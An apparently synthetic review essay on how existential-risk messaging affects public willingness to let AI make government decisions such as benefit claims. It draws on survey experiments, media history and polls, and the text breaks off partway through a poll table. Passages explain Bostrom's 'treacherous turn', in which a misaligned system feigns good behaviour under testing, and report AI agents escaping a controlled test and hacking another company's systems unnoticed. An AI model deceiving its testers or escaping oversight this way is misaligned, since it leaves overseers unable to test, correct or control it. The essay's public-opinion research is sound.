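# How existential-risk framing shapes public fears about delegating decisions to AI systems

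## The question, its terms and what could be expected

Existential-risk framing means presenting AI chiefly as a possible cause of human extinction or of humanity losing control of its future. Scientists, company heads and campaigners have publicly described AI this way since 2014, and in May 2023 leading figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meanwhile, governments have begun to explore using AI for tax returns, benefit claims and risk assessments in law enforcement. Does talk of extinction make people less willing to let such systems make decisions about them? Researchers have studied both fear of extinction from AI and willingness to delegate decisions to it, but seldom how the fear affects that willingness.

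In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave survey respondents in the United Kingdom different descriptions of how a welfare benefits office might work. In one, trained officials read every document by hand and check it against databases. A standard claim takes four to six weeks, and officials sometimes decide similar cases differently. In another, an AI system processes every application. It verifies the documents within minutes, notifies the applicant of anything missing and applies the same criteria to everyone. Straightforward claims often get approval within 24 hours.

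Suppose the claimant has read, more than once, that AI may end humanity. She has no obvious reason to judge the faster system differently, because the software in the benefits office reads payslips, while the warnings about extinction concern machines that nobody has built yet. But both are called AI, and if she believes that the builders of this technology cannot control it, she may not want it involved in decisions that affect her rent.

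### Who decides, and who is in control

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Accounts of how AI might cause such a catastrophe usually focus on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, and on loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. People usually contrast existential risks with immediate risks, which are harms that AI already causes or could soon cause, such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

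Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software, from simple scoring rules to AI models, to make or prepare decisions about people or policy. It includes assistance, in which the system informs or advises a person who still decides, and delegation, in which the system decides in place of a person. For example, a model assists if it flags a missing payslip and an official then decides the claim, but the decision is delegated if the model refuses the claim and the letter goes out.

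The distinction between assistance and delegation is clear in principle but hard to maintain in practice. In one description that Wuttke and colleagues wrote, a human supervisor must officially approve every benefit decision. After staff cuts, the remaining officers cannot keep up, so they approve most of the system's decisions without meaningful review, and an applicant who objects gets another AI review before any human looks at the case. The system formally assists the officers, but for the applicant the decision has been delegated to it. Survey questions often blur this distinction too. Wuttke and colleagues asked whether the state should use more or less artificial intelligence, and a respondent who wants "less" may be thinking of a machine that refuses claims or of one that checks for typing errors.

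"Control" is even more confusing, because the literature on extinction uses it for humanity's control over AI, while the literature on public administration discusses perceived control, which is how far a citizen feels able to influence, understand or challenge decisions made about her. A crude scoring rule, far less capable than a superintelligence, can leave her with no reasons for a decision and no way to appeal it. She might also have excellent rights of appeal against the benefits office while a laboratory is about to lose control of its most powerful system. Algocracy, government in which algorithms hold much of the power to decide, falls somewhere between, since citizens could lose their say even if the systems' makers kept control of them.

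Respondents may not distinguish between these meanings, and survey questions do not always help them do so. Wuttke and colleagues measured perceived loss of control by asking whether people agreed that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", along with a statement about "anonymous forces beyond my control". A person could agree because of superintelligence, the benefits office or the European Union. Many people feel they are losing control even when AI has not been mentioned. Respondents who had just read about human officials gave an average answer of 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly on the side of agreement.

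### From a message to a refusal

The extinction story would reduce this claimant's support for the benefits system only if several things happened in order. She would have to see the message and take it in, believe more strongly that AI could cause a catastrophe, develop a worse general attitude to AI, and then become less supportive of this particular delegation. Each step needs its own evidence, since a message may have one of these effects without having the next.

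The most evidence concerns the early steps, in which existential-risk framing changes what people believe about the risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a larger change among the audience at a Harvard book talk. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, if developers of advanced AI proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and those who already knew the topic changed their estimates least. Because these people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and already had a median estimate of 50%, the increase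 is weak evidence of how a headline affects someone who scrolls past it.

People can also take in a message without being moved to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the theme least able to mobilise people, in every demographic group. This result should be treated with some caution, because the paper is meant to advise on communication strategy and argues for messages about jobs and children. People who are slow to join a campaign may also still be afraid.

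A change in what people expect from AI may not automatically change their attitude towards it. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate short statements, 71 in all, about what AI might do within ten years. There was almost no correlation (0.05) between how likely people thought a development was and how good or bad they thought it would be. They fully expected criminals to misuse AI and hated the idea, but they also expected developments they minded much less. The study compares topics and does not track individuals as their beliefs change, but it is a reason not to assume that a person who comes to think catastrophe more likely must also come to like AI less.

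There is very little evidence on the last step, from a worse attitude to less support for a given use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) offers one hint. In this experiment, participants dealt with a manipulative AI agent, and some had an interface that exposed its tactics. Those who saw the tactics trusted the agent's intentions far less (average 3.51, against 5.02 without the interface), but their intended reliance on its advice changed less than their opinion of it. People can think badly of a system and keep using it, and a claimant who needs the money next week has a strong reason to do so.

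### Four things that could happen

Most critics and defenders of existential-risk framing seem to expect **spillover**, in which fear of an AI catastrophe lowers support for letting AI make everyday decisions. The psychology behind it is the affect heuristic. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed that people judge a thing's risks and benefits by their overall feeling about it. They draw on an "affective pool", all the positive and negative tags attached to their mental images of the thing, because this is quicker than weighing the pros and cons. If so, people who see a thing as riskier should also see it as less beneficial, even when its actual risks and benefits are unrelated.

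To test this, the researchers had just over 200 students rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text on each that covered only risks or only benefits, and then rate them again. After students read a paragraph on the good safety record of nuclear power, its judged risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Its judged benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph did not discuss benefits. By the same mechanism, a text about the dangers of AI should make AI seem less useful, even for tasks such as preparing payslips.

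The effect was far from universal. Of 657 attempts to shift a judgement, half worked as intended. In those cases, the judgement that the text had not addressed moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. In a separate study, Finucane and colleagues found a stronger inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit among students under time pressure (an average correlation of −0.37) than among those without it (−0.12). We would therefore expect more spillover from one judgement to the other in someone clicking through an online survey than in a claimant carefully working out what the new system means for her.

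Applying the theory to the benefits office requires a larger step. The students read about the safety of nuclear power and changed their minds about its benefits. Spillover requires a person to read about superintelligence and change her mind about a claims processor, which happens only if she has a single feeling about everything called AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* offers some support for this, since participants' trust in AI in general declined after they had met one manipulative agent, with or without the interface. However, they had dealt with that agent themselves, and reading a warning is a weaker experience. If spillover is real, a claimant who has absorbed the extinction story should like both the benefits system and the tax office's typo checker less, whether or not a human signs off the result.

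**Separation** predicts that she fears catastrophe but judges the benefits system on its merits. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes "risk as feelings", the fast and instinctive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and deliberation. Spillover relies on the feelings. Separation supposes that people do at least a little analysis when a question is concrete, such as how long a decision will take, how often decisions are wrong, or whether they can appeal. On this view, the message changes her answers about extinction but not her answer about the benefits office.

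People distinguish between uses of AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, found that support varies widely with the domain, the task and how well AI seems to fit that task. Brauner and colleagues' German respondents rated medical diagnosis as the most useful of the 71 developments and "decides about our death" as the least useful. In testing the distraction hypothesis (that talk of existential risk draws concern away from immediate risks), Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct clusters.

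None of this rules out spillover. A general bad feeling could lower support for every use of AI by the same half point without changing how the uses rank. A poll that finds high support for medical AI and low support for AI judges therefore cannot settle whether separation occurs, because separation concerns how support changes when people receive the message.

The **competence effect** works in the opposite direction. People who hear that AI could overpower humanity may also conclude that it is capable enough to calculate a household's income. The claimant might then prefer the system's assessment to a tired official's, especially where she wants a correct answer and a human makes the final decision. The prediction for delegation is less clear, because the story warns about capable machines that nobody oversees.

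Hoes and Gilardi found that existential headlines raise AI's perceived capability, which might explain such an effect, though the evidence would be weak. They asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms, and later suspected that this wording mixed up likelihood and impact. Someone could also believe that AI could cause a disaster without believing that it can read a tenancy agreement correctly.

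The last possibility is that the fear of losing control of decisions has an **independent source** and doesn't need a takeover story to produce it. The evidence comes from the favourable description of the benefits office with which this section began, and from matching descriptions of tax and bail, all of which contained only good news about AI. Compared with the description of human officials, they raised trust in government by half a point on the seven-point scale, but they also raised the sense of losing control by 0.36 points. Wuttke and colleagues explain such reactions with principal-agent theory, which deals with the difficulty of supervising those who act for us.

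If that is right, a claimant who has never heard of superintelligence feels the loss too, and the benefits system would be no more popular if campaigners stopped warning about existential risk. The claimant may also have other reasons for refusal that are unrelated to catastrophe, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's judgement, especially after seeing it err, even where it outperforms people. However, the experiment does not quite prove that these objections are independent of existential-risk framing. By 2025 few adults in Britain can have been completely unaware of the idea that AI might escape control, and some participants may have had it in mind while reading a description that left it out.

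Some of these rival expectations can hold at the same time. Separation is compatible with an independent source, since a person may worry about both extinction and her right of appeal without either worry affecting the other. Spillover and the competence effect could also operate in the same person and cancel out. An experiment would then find no change in support for the benefits system, and researchers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the message had no effect.

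### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of study bear on the question, and they differ in what they can show. A poll measures how many people give a certain answer at a certain time, and Dreksler and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the wording and order of the questions and on who is in the sample. They add that what people think about AI, what they feel about it and what they do are separate matters, and that the vast majority of survey questions cover only what people think. A correlational study shows that two answers go together. In the German survey, people who saw more risk in AI also saw less benefit (−0.64), as the affect heuristic predicts, but the same correlation would appear if age or unfamiliarity with technology explained both. A survey experiment gives randomly chosen respondents different texts or questions, so any differences in their answers beyond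 chance must come from what they were given. It usually measures the effect of a few minutes' reading on an answer that has no consequences for the respondent. A case, such as a benefits system that a government introduced and then withdrew, involves real claimants and real money, but its outcome has many possible causes, and there is no otherwise identical country with different headlines to compare it with.

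The ideal test would be a survey experiment in which each participant reads a randomly chosen text about AI and extinction, AI's immediate risks, or an unrelated subject. Without the text on immediate risks, a drop in support might show only that any bad news about AI reduces support for it. Participants would then answer questions about specific decisions, from low stakes (sorting forms and flagging a missing payslip) to high (refusing a claim, denying bail), each in one version where AI assists a person and another where the decision is delegated to AI. They would also report their belief in catastrophe, their general attitude to AI and their perceived control, so that researchers could see at which step the text stops having an effect. The order of the questions should vary, because a question about extinction can itself bring extinction to mind. It would be worth asking everyone again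 a month later.

Nobody appears to have tested how existential-risk framing affects public fears about delegating decisions to AI. The closest evidence comes from a side condition in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. To check that views could change at all in one sitting, the researchers gave a separate group of American readers a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The 97 readers who passed a comprehension test answered questions before and after reading the packet. Afterward, they had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make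 AI safe.

Their answers about AI taking over human work did not show the same change. This measure combined six questions, including whether people would prefer an AI doctor or an AI teacher to a human one, so it came closest to measuring attitudes to delegating a specific role to AI. The data were about seven times more probable if the packet had no effect than if it had one. On its face, this favours separation, but the six questions mix competence (will AI be as good as a doctor?) with preference (would you want an AI doctor?). A competence effect and a spillover could therefore have offset each other in the average, and the separate results for doctors and teachers were inconclusive.

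The design has further weaknesses for this purpose. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers before and after reading, without a control group. For safety testing and loss of control, they also used different questions before and after, so the questions could account for part of any change, or of any failure to find one. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, which is odd if worse attitudes are supposed to follow from belief in catastrophe. No question dealt with a decision by government. Larger experiments supply parts of what is missing. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned messages about catastrophe but did not ask about delegating any specific decision. Wuttke and colleagues asked respondents to imagine specific government decisions but did not show them a message about catastrophe.

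## How the superintelligence story reached the public, 2014 to 2026

People who take part in experiments on AI and extinction have usually heard already that AI could cause human extinction, whether from a film, a headline or a famous person. To interpret the results, it helps to know what the public had heard, who told them, and whether the warnings were about decisions like those a benefits office makes.

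### An old story with new tellers

Stories about thinking machines date back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, according to a Royal Society report on workshops held in 2017 and 2018. They also appeared outside fiction. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) note in *Strong and weak AI narratives* that journalists in the 1950s and 1960s largely presented computers as mysterious and frightening brains that were smarter than people. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design machines cleverer still, and he saw that people would need a way to keep such a machine under control.

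If 2014 was a turning point, newspaper coverage should have changed afterwards. The longest series comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), which searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for mentions of AI or robots. Fast and Horvitz paid three people to label each of about 8,000 paragraphs for its mood and for particular hopes and fears. One of the fears was loss of control, which they illustrated with Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that raised this fear was more than three times its level in the 1980s.

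But the newspaper's coverage of AI began its steep climb in late 2009, five years too early for 2014 to explain it. Fast and Horvitz note that the climb followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field. An article from that year describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. (Horvitz was one of the chairs of the panel behind the meeting, so he was studying a debate he had helped to start.)

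The series can't show whether 2014 made a further difference, because it contains too few mentions of loss of control. The labellers found only 231 over thirty years, even though the researchers counted a paragraph if just one of the three labellers saw the fear in it. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, so a regular reader in 2015 saw more fear of AI than a reader in 1990 but also much more enthusiasm.

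In the *New York Times*, the association between AI and science fiction peaked in the early 1990s, and "doomsday" was among the keywords most typical of AI articles from 2010 to 2015. The change in who told the story was clearer. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

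Musk and Hawking were famous, and they took a scenario most people knew only from films and presented it as a serious forecast. Neither was an AI researcher or added much to Bostrom's reasoning.

### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom's whole argument is about delegation. He treats controlling a superintelligence as a principal-agent problem, the same kind of problem that Wuttke and colleagues see in government use of AI. The people who build the machine are the principals, and they need the machine, their agent, to do what they want even when they can't follow what it is doing.

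In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that a machine could in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence alone would not make it kind or wise. Its makers would have to give it good goals, and they could easily get this wrong. If the goal were to make people smile, a weak system would tell jokes, but a sufficiently powerful one might find it more effective to paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin.

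Bostrom agrees that a machine clever enough to do this might realise that its makers meant something else. But if its goal is to produce smiles, and not to do what its makers had in mind, knowing their intentions gives it no reason to stop.

The next step in the argument is that a harmless-sounding goal could become dangerous, because a system can usually achieve more of any goal by staying switched on, preventing anyone from changing that goal and acquiring more resources. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that manages a factory and aims to make as many paperclips as possible. With enough power, it would turn the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips, without any hostility towards people. A modest target would not necessarily prevent this, because an AI aiming to make exactly one million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly and might keep consuming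 resources to check.

Bostrom doubts that engineers could find and correct the mistake by testing such a system, because of what he calls the treacherous turn. A system with the wrong goal that understands its own situation has a good reason to behave well while it is weak, since its makers would alter it or switch it off if it behaved badly. Good test results could therefore come from a safe system or from a dangerous one that is waiting until nobody can stop it. The turn depends on the system gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, which Bostrom considers more likely if it improves itself within days or weeks and leaves people little time to react.

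Only part of this applies to a benefits office. Suppose officials set their software to minimise overpayments, and it starts refusing anyone whose documents are unusual. The goal is badly specified, much as in Bostrom's examples, and claimants are harmed. But the software has no model of officials changing it and does nothing to prevent them, so they can rewrite the rule once somebody notices the refusals.

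A claimant who takes from Bostrom only the idea that machines do what we tell them, not what we mean, has a sensible reason to trust an automated benefits system less. She learns very little about that system from his argument that nobody could correct a superintelligence, because the argument assumes abilities the system doesn't have. Some of the spillover from existential risk to everyday decisions could therefore be a reasonable inference and not just a bad feeling about everything called AI.

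### From research priorities to a recognised fear

The first open letter was much milder than the warnings of 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a call for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Hawking, Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it. They asked for AI systems that do what people want them to do and did not mention extinction. The letter mattered mainly because people who built AI were now signing alongside famous outsiders.

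In *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), Robohub reported on a British Science Association survey that found 36% of the British public believed AI posed a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Without a comparable survey from before 2014, it's impossible to say how many of them believed this because of Musk or Hawking.

A survey published in 2019 gives a better picture of what people had heard. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about four hopes for AI and a corresponding fear for each. For example, they paired the hope that AI would strengthen the military with the fear of an "uprising", in which computers become more powerful than us. Respondents reported whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, how it made them feel and how likely they thought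 it was.

| Idea put to respondents | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| AI replaces people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| AI strengthens military power | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

The uprising was the third most familiar of the eight ideas, after AI that makes life easier and AI that replaces people. Only 16% thought it unlikely. However, the question did not mention extinction, and a person could agree that computers might become "more powerful than us" while thinking of chess or large technology companies.

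Some people also expressed fear without being asked about it. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of those who answered mentioned robots, and 7.7% expressed anxiety. Some just wrote "scary" or "creepy", and one person worried that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over".

The most useful result for delegation is that about 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and their answers were unrelated to which of the eight ideas they had heard of. People who knew the uprising story felt no more powerless than people who didn't. In their explanations, respondents mentioned companies that go ahead regardless, governments that don't listen, their own lack of expertise and the feeling that nobody would ever ask them. This suggests that the sense of powerlessness comes from something other than these stories. The evidence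 is only suggestive, because having heard a story is different from believing it, and the question was about AI's development, not perceived control.

Experts were mostly unhappy with what the public was hearing about AI. In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars came from fields including computing, literature, social science and engineering, and most worked on AI or its possible futures. Asked which stories dominated, they mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other work of fiction, followed by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Almost all considered superintelligence a matter for fiction. Several thought it drew attention away from current problems (the distraction hypothesis). One of them suggested that the vivid stories in Bostrom's book made existential risk easy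 to talk about, whether or not it was the greatest danger.

One scientist read HAL differently, and said it was an error of specification that the computer ranked the outcome of the mission above the lives of the crew. The 1968 film thus shows the problem Bostrom later described as a badly specified goal. It does not examine the people who wrote the specification, and the interviewees complained that science fiction generally leaves programmers out, which makes it hard to see who is responsible.

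Chubb and colleagues point out that they studied what experts believed about the stories, not the stories themselves. The interviews took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. One interviewee dismissed the comparison between AI and people as nonsense because AI could only do narrow, specific tasks, but that comment was about much weaker systems than the public knows now.

These scholars noted a lack of stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as heating a house, caring for older people or running public services. If they are right, people forming an opinion about AI in a benefits office can draw on many images of a takeover but very few of an AI system processing claims, whether well or badly.

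### Two letters and many headlines

ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022, and the warnings soon became much more urgent. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the most advanced model behind ChatGPT. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and said that such decisions must not be delegated to unelected technology leaders.

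The signatories used the word "delegation" for letting a few company heads decide, on everyone's behalf, whether to build dangerous machines. Their objection to this has little to do with letting AI assess claims. A reader could fully share it and still be happy for AI to process her tax return.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, about the risk of extinction. The Center explains that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the short text was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts shared those concerns. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. People who had thought of extinction as a subject for films and philosophers could now see that the heads of companies selling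 AI were worried about it too.

The statement was too short to explain how AI might cause extinction or which systems could do it. Bostrom had needed a long book to explain how an AI running a paperclip factory could cause a catastrophe. People who read the statement in a news report saw only its conclusion and the names of its signatories.

News coverage of AI grew rapidly in the same months. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines about AI from British news outlets between 1 January and 30 May 2023 and sorted them by theme. There were five times as many headlines in May as in January. The largest group, 248 headlines (37%), concerned "impending danger", ahead of the 26% that explained what AI was or announced a new product. The danger theme appeared in left-wing, right-wing and centrist papers.

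Roe and Perkins included headlines about any severe disruption to society in that 37%, such as robots taking jobs, not only those about extinction. One example reported a warning of "annihilation" from Musk, in a story about his plans to launch a rival to ChatGPT. They cite a 2018 study by Brennen of 760 British articles, which also found Musk constantly in the headlines and criticised the British press for preferring existential threats to more urgent and realistic dangers. Roe and Perkins stopped collecting headlines on the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so their data can show how alarming British headlines already were but not how the statement affected them.

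An article in the Columbia Journalism Review gathered examples of the period's alarmist coverage, including a headline announcing that the "Godfather of AI", Hinton, thought AI could kill humans and that there might be no way to stop it. According to the literature review in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), Sanguinetti and Palomo applied an index of AI anxiety to newspaper headlines and found more coverage and more negative feeling after the launch of ChatGPT.

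### "Strong" and "weak" stories about AI

Counting alarming headlines doesn't show which kind of AI they are about, so it helps to use the distinction that Bory, Natale and Katzenbach draw between strong and weak AI narratives. Strong narratives give AI human-like or superhuman faculties, and include stories about conscious chatbots, superintelligence and conflict between humans and machines. Weak narratives deal with the workings and effects of systems that do specific tasks, such as voice assistants or translation programs. Bory and colleagues think weak narratives matter more to the people who use AI or have to live with it.

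Both fiction and nonfiction can be strong or weak narratives. A film can be about plausible surveillance by a voice assistant, and a news report can be about machines that become conscious. Bostrom's book is a strong narrative, while an article on the benefits system would usually be a weak one. In these terms, spillover happens when a strong narrative lowers support for a system that people would otherwise know only from weak ones.

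The distinction fits existential risk poorly. It groups Bostrom with people who believe that chatbots have feelings, although his argument does not require consciousness and applies even to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It also fits recent AI poorly. Bory and colleagues class all existing systems, including chatbots, as narrow, but a single chatbot can now draft a letter, write software and explain a refused claim.

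Public bodies can use both kinds of story in one document. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, examined all eight reports that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and 2024 from its exercises in anticipating future technologies. He sorted their references to AI into strong and weak narratives. The strong ones were rare and appeared only in introductions, where they made the exercise seem urgent. The rest of each report dealt with specific uses of AI in health care and with problems such as poor data and bias. Few patients will read these specialist documents, but they show that officials who plan for AI in public services work mainly with a different picture of it from the one in the 2023 headlines.

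Large studies of the public debate seldom isolate existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports that earlier research on AI in the news had hardly engaged with risks. The broadest recent study, by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, uses computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024. The researchers also interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after the surge of public interest.

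Anthis and colleagues conclude that people make sense of AI by debating whether developers design its abilities or these emerge from training on a huge scale, whether it is a passive tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. Warnings of extinction belong to the debate over speed, but they also depend on the other two, because a passive tool that does only what its designers planned is an unlikely threat to humanity. The same beliefs could matter in the benefits office. A claimant who sees AI as a tool will probably blame officials for a wrong decision, while one who sees it as a mind may feel that a new decision-maker has taken charge. The study does not test this, and professionals may not think about AI as claimants do.

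### A call for a ban, and the events of 2026

The next campaign, organised by the Future of Life Institute, went much further than a pause. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is dated 27 March 2026, but the campaign had launched by 22 October 2025, when Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, also gives the October date.

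*Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (RTHK, 2025) reported that more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed by the time of the launch. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month. Many of the new signatories worked outside computing, including Prince Harry, the Pope's adviser on AI, an evangelical leader, Steve Bannon from the American right and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. People who distrusted scientists and technology companies could now hear the warning from someone they trusted.

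Not everyone in power welcomed it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that a senior White House science official had recently dismissed existential risk, and that the administration's AI adviser had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering. (Transformer discloses that its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute.)

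The campaigners clearly distinguished superintelligence from ordinary AI. According to Hardin, they wanted "controllable AI tools" for specific problems in fields such as health, energy and education. Several signatories, including the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, praised AI that would help to cure diseases while condemning machines that nobody could control. These statements contained no objection to AI in public services, and even some encouragement. The headlines about Prince Harry and a ban left most of this out. If existential-risk framing does reduce support for everyday uses of AI, it may do so against the wishes of the people who promote it.

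Until the summer of 2026, the case for existential risk rested on arguments and laboratory experiments. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Neri and Cozman, who argued that experts' public statements can amplify awareness of existential risk, and that this awareness may come more from those statements than from actual incidents. That summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew about it at first, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

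This was far from the catastrophe in Bostrom's book, because people found out while they could still respond. But the systems already existed, and their makers had failed to notice what they were doing, so the incident is hard to classify as either a strong or a weak narrative. It is also more relevant to delegation than a paperclip factory is, because a claimant might reasonably ask whether officials would notice if the benefits system did something nobody had told it to do. However, the incident is not evidence of how often payslip-checking software goes wrong.

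In September 2026 the warnings came from inside the AI companies. A researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI was on a path to wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. Employees also signed a letter on pacing development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work within the laboratories, that companies coordinate the speed of development and that governments cooperate worldwide. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed.

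Unlike Musk and Hawking, who had warned about other people's work, Amodei and Altman were asking for limits on their own. A warning that goes against the speaker's interest is usually more convincing, but it can also sound like an advertisement, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Chubb's interviewees already suspected large technology companies of overselling what AI could do. A reader who takes the warning as a claim about the product's power might come to expect more from AI in the benefits office, as the competence effect predicts.

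The news spread quickly. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and greater oversight. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and the poll figure doesn't measure how many had heard about the escaped agents or the resignation, or how many connected any of it with extinction.

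## What opinion polls show about extinction and loss of control

### Americans in 2018

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, the polling company YouGov asked 2,000 American adults how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be for humanity in the long run. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used this term for machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the median person. Twelve percent of respondents chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction, and another 22% chose "on balance bad". About a quarter expected a good outcome, and 18% said they didn't know.

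The 12% is a useful baseline, but it doesn't measure how many Americans thought AI might cause extinction, because each respondent could choose only one outcome. In an earlier survey that Zhang and Dafoe use for comparison, AI experts gave a probability for each outcome, averaging 9% for the extremely bad one and 27% for the extremely good one. A member of the public with the same beliefs would probably have chosen one of the good outcomes, and the survey would not have recorded the 9% chance they gave to the extremely bad one.

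The survey also contains an early hint of spillover. People who supported developing AI in general also tended to support developing high-level machine intelligence (a correlation of 0.61), and average support for the latter was only about a quarter of a point lower on a five-point scale. This could be because people have a single feeling about everything called AI, or because some people simply like new technology.

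Among graduates, 57% supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people who had at most finished high school. Yet when Zhang and Dafoe compared people with the same level of support for AI in general, those with a degree were more opposed to high-level machine intelligence. So at least some people were already judging the two technologies separately.

### The polls of autumn 2026

By September 2026, pollsters were asking directly whether AI could end humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure, with 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Politico had published a poll by the London firm Public First in which 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*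 (2026).

YouGov interviewed people in the same week for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times asked about slowing AI down. Two more polls followed in October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which asked about human control. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a syndicated ABC report in The Pulse of NH, gives results from the other, in which ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate extinction alongside other risks.

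The table gives each question as the pollster or the press reported it, which may differ slightly from what respondents saw or heard.

| Poll | Dates and respondents | Question as reported | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
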